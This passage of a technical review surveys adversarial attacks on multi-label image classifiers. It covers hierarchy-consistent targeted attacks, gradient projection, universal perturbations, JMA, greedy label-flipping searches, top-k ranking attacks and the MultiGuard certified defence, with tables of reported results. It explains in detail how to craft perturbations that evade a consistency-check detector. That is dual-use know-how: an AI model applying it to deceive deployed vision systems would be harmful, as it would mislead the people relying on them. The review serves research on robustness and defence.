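In a photograph of a person with a bicycle, an attack on "bicycle" removed that label but also removed "person" at budgets above 0.125 (with pixels scaled from 0 to 1). "Vehicle" and "wheeled vehicle" remained until the budget reached 0.2, so between these two budgets the network's output included a wheeled vehicle but no specific kind of vehicle and no person.

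Adding $L_B$ ought to protect "person". However, the gradients of the two losses, $g_A$ and $g_B$, often point in nearly opposite directions. On a network that recognises the 9,600 labels of OpenImages, a large photograph collection, their cosine similarity was mostly −0.8 or lower. (The paper defines the first loss with respect to the original labels and raises it. With that definition a negative value would mean that the two goals agree, so its measurements make sense only with the signs used here.)

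Suppose the cosine similarity is $-c$ and $g_B$ is $m$ times as long as $g_A$. A small step against the summed gradient then lowers $L_A$ at a rate proportional to

$$1 - mc.$$

With $c = 0.8$, this is zero when $m = 1.25$. If $g_B$ is any longer, an attack on "bicycle" makes the network more confident that there is a bicycle. $L_B$ is a sum over thousands of labels, so its gradient can easily be that long.

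Mahmood and Elhamifar suspect spurious correlations that the network learned in training. But no single pair of labels has to be strongly correlated, because many weak relations can obstruct an attack as much as one strong relation. For example, if 64 kept labels have mutually perpendicular gradients of equal length, and each gradient has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the target's gradient, their sum has a cosine similarity of $64 \times 0.1 / \sqrt{64} = 0.8$ with the target's gradient.

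### Extending the change set along a hierarchy

Even a successful attack on "bicycle" alone can leave a contradictory output, one that includes "wheeled vehicle" but not "bicycle", "car" or "motorbike". Mahmood and Elhamifar therefore add labels to the set being changed until the output is consistent. They take the relations among labels from WordNet, a database that records, for example, that a bicycle is a kind of wheeled vehicle. For PASCAL VOC they added 15 general labels such as "vehicle" to the original 20 and trained networks on all 35. For NUS-WIDE they increased the number of labels from 80 to 116.

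The search starts at each target and moves up and down the hierarchy. When the attacker removes "bicycle", the search adds its parent "wheeled vehicle" to the set of labels to change unless another kind of wheeled vehicle is present, then checks the parent's parent in the same way. When the attacker removes "vehicle", the search also adds every kind of vehicle in the prediction, except those with another parent that is still present. The resulting set, called the consistent target set, depends on the image. For the target "bicycle", it also contains "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle" if the bicycle is the only vehicle, but the attacker can remove "bicycle" alone if there is also a car.

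Mahmood and Elhamifar count an output as consistent if it obeys two rules. A parent label may be present only if at least one of its children is present, and it must be absent if all its children are absent. These rules are logically equivalent. As written, they allow "car" without "vehicle", although the paper gives that combination as a sign of an attack.

### Projecting the gradient

The second part of the method replaces the sum of losses with a constraint. The attack lowers $L_A$ for the extended change set while holding $L_B$ at its original value. To a linear approximation, $L_B$ stays the same if the perturbation is orthogonal to $g_B$. The matrix

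$$P = I - \frac{g_B\, g_B^\top}{\|g_B\|_2^2}$$

removes the part of any vector that lies along $g_B$, and the attack's step for an $L_\infty$ budget is

$$\Delta = -\epsilon\, \frac{P\,\text{sign}(g_A)}{\|P\,\text{sign}(g_A)\|_\infty}.$$

The attack repeats this with Auto-PGD's adaptive step sizes. For an $L_2$ step along the projected gradient, a cosine similarity of −0.8 would slow the attack to $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ of its original speed, but the step never raises $L_A$ to first order, however long $g_B$ is.

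The sign version lacks this guarantee because it projects the signs of the gradient instead of solving for the best permitted step, which can give a different result. For example, with two pixels, $g_A = (10, 1)$ and $g_B = (-2, -1)$, the permitted steps are multiples of $(1, -2)$. The formula gives $(0.5\epsilon, -\epsilon)$, which raises $L_A$ by $4\epsilon$, while the opposite step would lower it by the same amount. Such reversals are probably rare with hundreds of thousands of pixels.

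A single constraint on the total loss also doesn't keep each label unchanged. Suppose "person" and "dog" are both in the keep set with logits of 0.5, so that each contributes a loss of 0.47. If the logit for "person" falls to −0.1 and the logit for "dog" rises to 1.49, the total is still 0.95, but the network no longer predicts "person". Constraining every label separately would require a gradient for each, which means thousands of backward passes per step on OpenImages, whereas the summed loss needs only one.

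On OpenImages, the method uses projection only when the cosine similarity is −0.85 or lower, according to Mahmood and Elhamifar's supplement. Otherwise, it scales the two gradients to the same length and adds them, which prevents $g_B$ from dominating. Using projection more often raised the success rate but also changed more of the other labels.

### Results on three collections

The tests use three measures. The first is the share of images on which every target label flips. The second is the share on which every target label flips and the output is also consistent. The third, the non-target flip rate, is the share of labels outside the consistent target set that flip. It is computed only on images where the attack succeeds, so an attack that succeeds only on easy images can look very precise.

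The following results, in per cent, are for ML-GCN with one target label and an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 steps on the 0–255 scale.

| Attack | VOC, target flipped | VOC, and consistent | VOC, non-target flips | NUS-WIDE, target flipped | NUS-WIDE, and consistent | NUS-WIDE, non-target flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_A$ only | 100.0 | 75.5 | 4.9 | 99.7 | 43.5 | 1.5 |
| $L_A + L_B$ | 99.9 | 68.9 | 3.0 | 96.4 | 27.4 | 0.4 |
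| Extended change set and projection | 100.0 | 99.4 | 2.7 | 99.2 | 95.8 | 0.5 |

With one target, all three attacks succeed on nearly every image, but they differ in their effects on the related labels. With three targets on NUS-WIDE, the share of consistent results fell to 31.2% for the plain attack and 87.8% for the projection attack.

With about 31 unrelated labels on VOC, a non-target flip rate of 2.7% means nearly one unwanted change per image on average. The attack produces consistent outputs much more reliably than it preserves the rest of the prediction.

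On these two collections, the attack's success probably comes from the extended change set rather than the projection. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2022) describes an earlier version of the method that used the extended set with the simple sum of losses. At a budget of only 0.004, that version flipped the target and left a consistent output on 100% of the VOC images and 99.6% of the NUS-WIDE images for ML-GCN.

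Projection matters on OpenImages, where the keep set is very large. The supplement compares three attacks that use the extended change set and a budget of 0.05.

| How the attack treats the other labels | 1 target flipped | 3 targets flipped | 5 targets flipped | 5 targets, and consistent | 5 targets, non-target flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.1% | 82.1% | 0.88% |
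| Adds $L_B$ | 91.4% | 22.5% | 10.1% | 8.8% | 0.02% |
| Projection | 100.0% | 99.0% | 96.5% | 82.0% | 0.06% |

Adding $L_B$ makes the attack fail as the number of targets grows. Ignoring the non-target labels works as well as projection for changing the targets and keeping the output consistent, but it changes about 84 unrelated labels per image out of 9,600, compared with about 6 for projection. The official hierarchy covers only 600 of the labels, so changing the rest can't make an output inconsistent.

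### What the consistency measure rewards

The consistency measure favours the projection attack, which chooses its change set from the same hierarchy that the test uses to judge the output. The other two attacks do not use the hierarchy. The attack with $L_A + L_B$ is at a particular disadvantage because it is designed to remove "bicycle" and keep "wheeled vehicle". If it does this perfectly on an image with no other vehicle, the test counts the result as a failure.

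The OpenImages comparison is fairer because all three versions receive the extended set. With three or more targets, the attack that uses label relations loses its advantage in consistency over the attack that ignores the other labels, but it still makes far fewer unrelated changes.

The share of images with consistent outputs also varies with the set-up. For ML-GCN on VOC, the attack with $L_A + L_B$ reached 5.1% in the 2022 experiments and 68.9% in the later ones. The budgets and the choice of targets differed, and neither paper explains the gap.

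Still, an attacker has good reason to keep the labels consistent if the defender checks for contradictions. In the 2022 tests on ML-GCN, Mahmood and Elhamifar checked the whole hierarchy and caught 71.9% of successful plain attacks on VOC and 95.2% on NUS-WIDE. The same check caught none of the successful attacks that used the extended change set and $L_B$. WordNet is public, so a defender can't assume that the attacker doesn't know it.

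The check is therefore useful mainly against attackers who haven't anticipated it, and only on networks that output both general and specific labels. An ordinary VOC network lacks the 15 added labels, so there are few relations among its labels to check.

A detector also needs to raise few false alarms, and the 2022 paper doesn't report how often the check raises them. Unaltered images can produce inconsistent outputs too. For example, a tractor is a wheeled vehicle but not a bicycle, car or motorbike, so a correct prediction would break the rule that every wheeled vehicle is one of those three. Suppose one image in 1,000 is adversarial, and the check catches 95% of these but also flags 5% of ordinary images. In 100,000 images, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones.

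### One perturbation for each label

The attacks so far compute a new perturbation for every image. The universal perturbations of Mahmood and Elhamifar, by contrast, are sums of patterns that work on many images, with one pattern $u_i$ for each label:

$$u_A = \sum_{i \in A} u_i.$$

They then clip the sum to the budget, here 0.05, or about 13 steps on the 0–255 scale.

Patterns learned separately fail when added together, so the training procedure trains each pattern in combination with others. While training the pattern for "person", for example, it adds a random mixture of the other labels' patterns and still requires "person" to disappear. It also penalizes any sign change in a label whose pattern is not in the mixture. Another version searches for the most disruptive mixture at each step instead of drawing one at random, but it took longer and performed worse.

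The test used 100 of the OpenImages labels. The goal of each attack was to stop the network from detecting chosen labels in images that contained them. The table gives the percentage of images on which the attack hid all the chosen labels.

| Universal perturbation | 1 target | 2 targets | 5 targets | 10 targets | 20 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned for the exact set of targets | 97.6 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 96.8 |
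| Sum of patterns learned separately | 97.6 | 29.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of patterns learned with random mixtures | 97.3 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 95.2 |

The composed patterns do almost as well as patterns learned for each exact set, and they take much less time to train. On NUS-WIDE, Mahmood and Elhamifar report that a training iteration that serves every combination takes about 11 hours, while learning just 105 chosen sets directly takes 47 hours.

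However, the non-target flip rate is higher, rising from 0.72% with one target to 1.67% with 20, compared with 0.64% and 1.47% for directly learned patterns. On NUS-WIDE it is about 8%, so some of the success may come from hiding labels in general. Patterns learned on one NUS-WIDE network hid five labels on 75.4% of images when transferred to another, but patterns learned on the second network never succeeded on the first.

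Simple addition treats the labels as independent, a limitation that Mahmood and Elhamifar acknowledge. An attacker who wants to hide "cat" but keep "animal" has to accept either fewer successes or more unwanted changes. For a single target on NUS-WIDE, doubling the weight of the penalty lowered the non-target flip rate from 8.3% to 6.6%, but also lowered the success rate from 98.5% to 85.5%.

### The Jacobian-induced Mahalanobis distance attack

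Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *JMA*, take account of label correlation without a hierarchy. Their attack, the Jacobian-induced Mahalanobis distance attack (JMA), looks for the smallest perturbation that gives every label its desired value, assuming that the logits are linear. Let $J$ be the matrix whose rows are the input gradients of the logits. The shortest perturbation that moves the logits by $d$ is the pseudo-inverse step from the DeepFool version of Song and colleagues, here applied to the logits, and its squared length is

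$$\|\delta\|_2^2 = d^\top (JJ^\top)^{-1} d.$$

The length is a Mahalanobis distance, so moving two positively correlated logits in the same direction counts as shorter than moving them by the same amounts in opposite directions. The acceptable set of logits nearest in Euclidean distance may therefore require a larger change to the image than one farther away.

The attack then has to choose $d$. As before, $s_i$ is the sign that label $i$'s logit should have after the attack, so the conditions are $s_i(z_i + d_i) \geq 0$. Tondi and colleagues convert this into an equivalent problem with one weight $\lambda_i \geq 0$ for each label:

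$$\min_{\lambda \geq 0}\; \frac{1}{2}\Big\|\sum_i \lambda_i s_i \nabla_x z_i\Big\|_2^2 + \sum_i \lambda_i s_i z_i, \qquad \delta = \sum_i \lambda_i s_i \nabla_x z_i.$$

This is a non-negative least-squares problem, for which fast solvers exist. The perturbation is a weighted sum of label gradients, each signed to move its label's score in the intended direction. A kept label gets a weight of zero if the attack on the other labels wouldn't change it.

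In the earlier two-label example with a cosine similarity of 0.9, the solution gives the label to be removed a weight of 2.9 and the label to be kept a weight of 2.1. The perturbation has the minimum length of 1.36. If the kept label's score starts at 3 instead of 0.5, the weights are 1 and 0, so the attack avoids the needlessly long step of the DeepFool version.

On a real network, the full step may fail. If it does, the attack moves only a short distance in the same direction, recomputes $J$ and tries again. When a full step succeeds, the attack uses a binary search to shorten it. Each round needs a gradient for every label, which is manageable for 20 or 80 labels but would be slow for the 9,600 labels in OpenImages.

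The main experiments used an Inception v3 network on VOC 2012, with 200 images. Tondi and colleagues count an attack as successful only if all 20 labels match the target, including those that should stay the same. The table gives each attack's best success rate in per cent.

| Labels to flip | JMA | Carlini–Wagner | Linear programming | Mahmood and Elhamifar's projection attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
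| About 2, from label sets in the training data | 100 | 100 | 58 | 12 |
| 5, chosen at random | 95 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, chosen at random | 88 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| All 20 | 26 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

JMA was also much faster. With about two labels to flip, it took about 7 seconds per image, compared with 470 for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

The projection attack did poorly here, although it flipped its targets almost every time in its inventors' tests. Those tests tolerated changes to other labels, whereas here a single unwanted change counts as a failure. The stricter criterion doesn't fully explain the results, because the attack matched only 74% of the labels in the five-flip test, and an unaltered image would match 75%. The attack evidently achieved little, perhaps because its budget was too small or because the targets were unlike those it was designed for. VOC's original labels have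 no hierarchy, and random flips include additions as well as removals. On NUS-WIDE, with targets that respected the hierarchy, the attack succeeded on 20% of images, and on 48% when the goal was to remove every label, whereas JMA succeeded on all of them.

### Flipping ten labels, or twenty

When Tondi and colleagues let the Carlini–Wagner attack run for 5,000 iterations, it changed up to 10 of 20 labels in a chosen way on 72% of images. It took about eight times as long as JMA's best run, but the result contradicts their claim that such changes are "out of reach" of all earlier attacks.

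An older result makes the claim harder to defend. When Song and colleagues tried to flip all 20 labels on VOC 2012, also with an Inception v3 network, their Carlini–Wagner attack left only 5.2% of the labels unflipped. That is an average of 1.04 unflipped labels per image, so at least 90% of the images must have had ten or more labels flipped. Tondi and colleagues report that the same attack flipped at most 9% of the labels in their version of this test, while JMA flipped 68%.

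Song and colleagues' average doesn't show how often all 20 labels flipped on the same image. If the failures were independent, all 20 would flip on about 34% of images, since $0.948^{20} \approx 0.34$. But an average of just over one failure per image could also mean that every image had at least one failure, so their result can't be ranked against JMA's 26%. It also doesn't show that the attack could flip ten chosen labels and leave the other ten unchanged, as JMA did.

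The two Carlini–Wagner results on VOC 2012 may differ so much because the networks, which had the same architecture, were trained with different losses, or because the attacks used different settings. Song and colleagues started the weight on the label conditions at 100,000, whereas Tondi and colleagues started it at 0.01 to 0.5. The attack seems to have gone wrong in some of the later tests. On MS-COCO, with 10 of 80 labels to flip, it matched only 76% to 80% of the target labels on one network, although the unaltered image would have matched 87.5%. In the ten-flip tests on VOC, the attack's reported results for two quite different networks are identical except for running time, so one set is probably a copying error.

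JMA's own results are less open to doubt. It flipped ten random labels and left the others unchanged on every image for three more VOC networks, two MS-COCO networks and one NUS-WIDE network, usually in under two minutes per image. If its reported errors are mean squares, as their name implies, the ten-flip attack on Inception v3 changed pixel values by a root-mean-square of about 4 on the 0–255 scale. Flipping all 20 labels changed them by about 8.5, close to the 10.0 that Song and colleagues' attack needed.

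## Experiments with non-targeted and top-k attacks on many labels

An attacker who wants to cause any error in a multi-label network has to flip only one label, so a high success rate is a poor measure of the damage an attacker can do. Researchers have mostly replaced this goal with the harder one of flipping as many labels as possible with a single perturbation.

### Searching for the largest set of labels

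Yang, Han and Zhang (2020), in *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers*, measure how vulnerable a classifier is at an input $x$ by the largest number of labels that a perturbation within the budget can flip:

$$C^*(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \leq \epsilon} \sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[h_i(x+\delta) \neq y_i\right].$$

The attacker doesn't care which labels flip, but still has to find a set that can flip together. With 20 labels there are over a million sets, and the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Yang and colleagues build the set greedily:

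1. Start with an empty set and no perturbation.
2. For each label outside the set, divide the size of its score by the length of its input gradient, both taken at the current perturbed input. This is DeepFool's estimate of the distance to the threshold.
3. Add the label with the smallest distance, choosing at random among near-equals.
4. Run a targeted attack that flips every label in the set.
5. Go back to step 2 unless the perturbation has used up the budget.

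Because step 2 uses the perturbed input, the search benefits from label correlation. If flipping "bicycle" has already lowered the score for "person", the search tries "person" sooner. A more literal greedy search would run a full attack for every candidate label. By the paper's formulas, it needs 164 attacks to reach a set of 10 labels out of 20, while the fast version needs 9.

The paper also proves that a randomised greedy search reaches at least a quarter of the best possible value of the objective $|S| - \|\delta_S\|_2^2$, the number of labels in the set $S$ minus the squared length of the perturbation that flips them. The proof assumes that each label adds less to the objective the more labels the set already contains. Correlated labels, the interesting case for multi-label attacks, can break this condition, and the guarantee then doesn't apply. In the earlier two-label example, with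 scores of 1 and 0.5 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, flipping label 1 takes a perturbation of length 1, flipping label 2 takes 0.5, and flipping both takes only 1. Adding label 1 to the empty set raises the objective by 0, but adding it after label 2 raises it by 0.25.

The experiments are stronger evidence for the method. They used linear classifiers on Creepware (966 phone-surveillance apps with 16 labels) and Genbase (662 proteins with 27 labels), and Inception v3 on VOC 2012 and Planet (satellite photographs with 17 labels). Both greedy searches flipped clearly more labels than adding labels at random, choosing in advance the labels that were easiest to flip individually, or following the gradient of the total loss. The difference was largest at small budgets, and the fast search did about as well as the slow one. None of the comparisons includes the true maximum number of flipped labels,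 so an attacker might be able to flip more.

### What makes a classifier easier to attack

Yang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the loss under attack. For a linear classifier with weight matrix $W$, the worst-case loss on the training data is at most

$$\text{loss on unaltered data} + \max(\|W\|, 1)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\|W\|$ is the spectral norm, the most that $W$ can stretch any perturbation. The bound for new data adds terms that grow with the rank of $W$, the number of independent directions among the labels' weight vectors, and shrink as the training set grows. A similar bound holds for neural networks.

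The rank terms are the same with and without an attacker, so they relate to how well the classifier generalises. Only the spectral norm multiplies the attacker's budget. The bound is also very loose. For Creepware, with half the apps used for training, one of its terms alone exceeds 15, while a classifier that outputs zero for every label has a loss of 4.

To test the idea, Yang and colleagues penalised the nuclear norm of the weight matrix (the sum of its singular values), which lowers the rank and also shrinks the weights. In the image networks they penalised only the last layer. The table combines their F1 scores on unaltered data with flip counts from a follow-up paper, *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* (Yang, Han and Zhang, 2021). Macro-F1 weights all labels equally, however rare. The $L_2$ budgets are 0.5 for Creepware, 10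 for VOC 2012 and 2 for Planet. If the VOC images have Inception's usual 299 by 299 pixels, a budget of 10 is a root-mean-square change of about 2.5 on the 0–255 scale.

| Data | Penalty weight | Labels flipped | Micro-F1, unaltered | Macro-F1, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creepware | none | 13.5 of 16 | 0.760 | 0.662 |
| Creepware | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.752 | 0.620 |
| Creepware | 0.01 | 4.3 | 0.600 | 0.343 |
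| VOC 2012 | none | 10.8 of 20 | 0.827 | 0.736 |
| VOC 2012 | 0.01 | 8.5 | 0.819 | 0.709 |
| VOC 2012 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.602 | 0.143 |
| Planet | none | 13.1 of 17 | 0.822 | 0.361 |
| Planet | 0.01 | 10.5 | 0.819 | 0.347 |
| Planet | 0.1 | 7.1 | 0.695 | 0.192 |

On Creepware, a moderate penalty halved the number of flips with little loss of performance. On VOC 2012, the number halved only once macro-F1 had fallen to 0.143, which means the network had stopped recognising most kinds of object. Adversarial training helped less than the penalty did, which is surprising given its success on multiclass networks.

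### How an attack spreads from label to label

The 2021 study asks how far a perturbation that flips one label also affects the others. It calls this "transferability", although the effect happens inside one network. For a linear classifier with weight vector $w_j$ for label $j$, its measure of spread is

$$\max_S \Big\|\sum_{j \in S} y_j w_j\Big\|_2,$$

the fastest rate at which a perturbation can raise the labels' summed hinge loss. For 20 labels with weight vectors of length 1, it is about 4.5 if the vectors are perpendicular and 20 if all the vectors $y_j w_j$ point the same way.

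Yet multi-label networks are usually more accurate when they learn which labels go together. Yang and colleagues argue that aligned weight vectors are less varied, so the trained classifier carries less information about its particular training examples and generalises better. They show only that alignment lowers an upper limit on that information, not that it lowers the information itself. It is plausible that correlation improves accuracy but increases vulnerability, though the claim about accuracy rests more on earlier experience than on the proof.

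Their defence adds a penalty to the training loss, based on

$$\max_S \Big\|\sum_{j \in S} \frac{\nabla_x z_j}{z_j}\Big\|_2.$$

For a single label, this measure is one divided by the estimated distance to the label's threshold. For several labels, it is large when they are close to their thresholds and one perturbation can push them all across. It doesn't require a budget, so a developer can compute it before deciding how strong an attacker to expect. It ranked classifiers in the same order as the greedy search, but there were only five classifiers per dataset, all made by strengthening one penalty.

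The next table gives micro-F1 under attack. The version in the middle penalises each label's gradient separately and ignores alignment.

| Data | $L_2$ budget | No penalty | Labels penalised separately | Labels penalised jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creepware | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Creepware | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| VOC 2012 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| VOC 2012 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
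| Planet | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Planet | 1 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Roughly half of the improvement comes from making each label harder to flip on its own, and the rest from treating the labels jointly. All three classifiers remain fragile. On VOC 2012, a budget of 1 is a root-mean-square change of only about a quarter of a step on the 0–255 scale.

On Creepware, the strongest penalty cut the average alignment between labels' weight vectors from 0.23 to 0.12. Micro-F1 on unaltered apps fell from 0.76 to 0.70 and macro-F1 from 0.66 to 0.46, so performance probably fell most on rare labels. This fits the predicted trade-off, but the penalty also shrinks gradients, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of either change is due to label correlation.

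### Spending a budget on labels that can flip

Van Thiel proposes two methods to reduce wasted budget, one that targets only the labels nearest their thresholds and one that uses a loss favouring those labels. Both need an estimate of how many labels can flip at a given budget, which van Thiel gets by attacking sample images with increasing budgets and fitting a curve to the number of flips. If the curve predicts 20 flips out of 80 labels, the first method targets about 33, because roughly 60% of well-chosen targets flip. The second method weights binary cross-entropy by half the predicted share of flips, here 0.125, and the loss that favours nearby labels by 0.875.

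The table compares both with the plain summed cross-entropy on all labels. It shows the average number of flips under an $L_\infty$ budget.

| Network and data | Budget | All labels, plain loss | Nearest labels only | All labels, mixed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, VOC 2007 | 0.0041 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Convolutional, VOC 2007 | 0.0082 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| Convolutional, NUS-WIDE | 0.014 | 28.3 | 22.3 | 31.5 |
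| Convolutional, NUS-WIDE | 0.028 | 52.0 | 39.2 | 52.0 |
| Query2Label, NUS-WIDE | 0.046 | 20.9 | 24.8 | 27.7 |

On the convolutional NUS-WIDE network, choosing targets made the attack worse. This network gives nearly all absent labels very low scores, and the scores hardly predict which labels are easy to add. The method also keeps its first choice of targets throughout the attack, whereas the mixed loss can shift toward different labels as the scores change. Yang and colleagues' greedy search also avoids a fixed choice by remeasuring the distances after adding each label, but van Thiel didn't include it in the comparison.

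### Attacks on the top k labels

Image-tagging systems and search engines often show a fixed number of labels, the $k$ with the highest scores. An attacker then has to change the ranking, whatever the thresholds are. Sorting is awkward for gradient methods, so *TkML-AP* uses a known identity for the sum of the $k$ largest scores:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} f_{[j]} = \min_\lambda \Big\{k\lambda + \sum_j \max(0,\, f_j - \lambda)\Big\},$$

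where $f_{[j]}$ is the $j$th highest of the scores $f_1, \dots, f_m$. With scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 and $k = 2$, the sum is 1.6. Setting $\lambda = 0.5$ gives $1 + 0.4 + 0.2$, also 1.6, and any other value between 0.4 and 0.7 does the same. The variable $\lambda$ acts as a movable threshold between the labels that the system shows and the rest.

In the targeted attack, the attacker chooses a set $T$ of $k$ wrong labels to fill the top $k$ places. The attack minimises the total of the top $k$ scores minus the total of the target scores, which the identity turns into

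$$\min_{\lambda,\delta}\; \frac{\beta}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2 + \sum_{j \in T} \max(0,\, \lambda - f_j) + \sum_{j \notin T} \max(0,\, f_j - \lambda).$$

If the targets are the labels at 0.4 and 0.2, all four labels are on the wrong side of $\lambda = 0.5$, and the attack pushes all of them. Song and colleagues' Rank I compares only the highest unwanted label with the lowest wanted one, so it moves two labels at a time.

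The non-targeted attack tries to push every true label out of the top $k$. This happens once the highest true label scores no more than the label in place $k+1$. Writing $Y$ for the set of true labels, the attack minimises

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2 + \lambda + \frac{1}{m-k}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max\Big(0,\; \max_{y \in Y} f_y - f_j - \lambda\Big).$$

When minimised over $\lambda$, the last two terms equal the average gap between the highest-scoring true label and the $m-k$ lowest-scoring labels. Reducing that average to zero would push the true labels to the bottom of the ranking, but the attack stops as soon as it succeeds.

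On 1,000 VOC 2012 images and 1,000 MS-COCO images, the non-targeted attack succeeded at least 98.3% of the time for $k$ = 3, 5 and 10. An adapted DeepFool succeeded on 89% to 94% of the VOC images and 61% to 68% of the COCO images, and its perturbations were 3 to 28 times as large.

When the attacker planned for three labels but the system showed five, success fell from 99.6% to 3.6% on VOC and from 100% to 26.5% on COCO, because the attack had stopped early, with the true labels only just below the top three. An attacker who doesn't know $k$ can plan for a longer list, and planning for ten labels instead of three required a perturbation only 20% to 24% larger.

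Targeted success depended much more on the labels chosen. The table gives success rates in per cent, with Rank I's in brackets.

| Target labels | VOC, $k=3$ | VOC, $k=10$ | COCO, $k=3$ | COCO, $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring wrong labels | 96.6 (96.2) | 86.4 (84.2) | 100 (100) | 99.8 (99.8) |
| Random wrong labels | 89.8 (86.0) | 76.4 (67.7) | 99.9 (99.8) | 94.5 (84.2) |
| Lowest-scoring wrong labels | 75.8 (68.0) | 57.0 (39.1) | 91.4 (90.0) | 73.1 (59.0) |

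The new loss helps most when there are many difficult targets, as one would expect if moving two labels at a time weakens Rank I. However, the paper's formula for the success rate uses only the true labels, even for targeted attacks, so it is unclear whether an attack had to produce the exact target set to count as a success.

### Giving credit for partial success

Su, Wu and Zhu, in *Multi-label Adversarial Attack with New Measures and Self-paced Constraint Weighting*, object to that formula for another reason. Suppose the true labels are 2, 3 and 4, and after the attack the system shows 1, 2 and 3. The formula counts this as a complete success, although two true labels remain. They replace it with the share of true labels still visible,

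$$\frac{|Y \cap \hat{Y}_k|}{\min(|Y|, k)},$$

where $\hat{Y}_k$ is the set of labels shown. In the example this is 2/3. They call it a Jaccard index, though the usual Jaccard index divides by the number of labels in either set, which would give 1/2.

The new success rate for non-targeted attacks can never exceed the old one under the two printed formulas, but it does in nearly all the reported results. For example, the adapted Carlini–Wagner attack on OpenImages with $k = 5$ scores 66.1% by the new measure and 14.2% by the old one. The experiments must therefore have used a stricter rule for the old rate, presumably that every true label had to disappear.

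Su and colleagues also give less weight to conditions that are hard to satisfy. In one photograph of a person, a motorbike and a boat, an attack with equal weights pushed only "boat" below 0.5, leaving "person" at 0.62 and "motorbike" at 0.55. Cutting the weight on "person" to 0.1 let the attack remove both "motorbike" and "boat", while "person" rose to 0.87. Their method sets these weights automatically, based on how far each condition is from being met, and adds difficult labels back while the attack is making progress. Like van Thiel's mixed loss, it leaves some labels unflipped in order to flip others.

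The gains over *TkML-AP* are mostly small. With $k = 10$ on VOC 2012, non-targeted success rose from 87.9% to 91.4%, and targeted success with the lowest-scoring labels rose from 36.4% to 37.5%. These targeted attacks scored 78.3% on the softer measure, so many of the failed attacks still put most of the targets in the top ten.

### A guaranteed minimum

*MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) proves a minimum number of true labels that will remain in the top $k$ under any attack within an $L_2$ budget $R$, whereas an attack experiment shows only how many labels a particular attack changed. The defence makes 1,000 copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, and takes an ordinary multi-label network's top few labels for each copy. It then outputs the $k$ labels that appeared most often.

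A small perturbation can only slightly change the mixture of noisy images that the network sees. If a true label appears with probability $p$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then after the attack its probability is at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - R/\sigma\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A false label's probability can rise to at most the same expression with a plus sign. With $R = \sigma = 0.5$, a true label that appears on 90% of copies must still appear on at least 61%, while a false label on 5% can reach at most 26%. The true label is certain to stay ahead.

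Treating labels together gives a stronger guarantee. Suppose the network outputs one label per copy, and two true labels each appear on 45% of copies. Considered separately, either could fall to 13%. But their combined share is 90%, which can fall only to 61%, so at least one of them must keep 30% or more. This proves that one of the two labels survives, though not which one.

On 500 VOC 2007 images with $k = 3$ and $R = 0.5$, Jia and colleagues guarantee that 66.4% of the true labels stay in the top three on average. An earlier multiclass certificate, applied to each label separately, guarantees 51.6%. The guaranteed precision is only 31.3%, partly because the system always outputs three labels, so precision can't exceed one third on an image with one true label.

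The guaranteed F1 score is 0.426. If the paper measures pixels from 0 to 1, as is usual for such defences, its budget matches the budget of 1 in Yang and colleagues' VOC 2012 tests, where pixels run from −1 to 1. The attack in those tests reduced micro-F1 to 0.20 without a defence and to 0.30 with the joint penalty. The datasets and the exact scores differ, but it is impressive that the guaranteed minimum is higher than another defence's measured result. Su and colleagues' non-targeted attacks had ten times this budget, so their near-total success on undefended networks doesn't contradict the guarantee.

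MultiGuard's guarantee also leaves out much of what a flip-counting attacker does. It limits how many true labels an attacker can remove, but it doesn't stop the attacker from choosing which false labels fill the remaining places. With an $L_2$ budget of 0.7, van Thiel's attacks flipped 5 to 7 of Query2Label's 80 labels on MS-COCO photographs. These photographs contain about three kinds of object on average, so at least some of the flips were probably additions.
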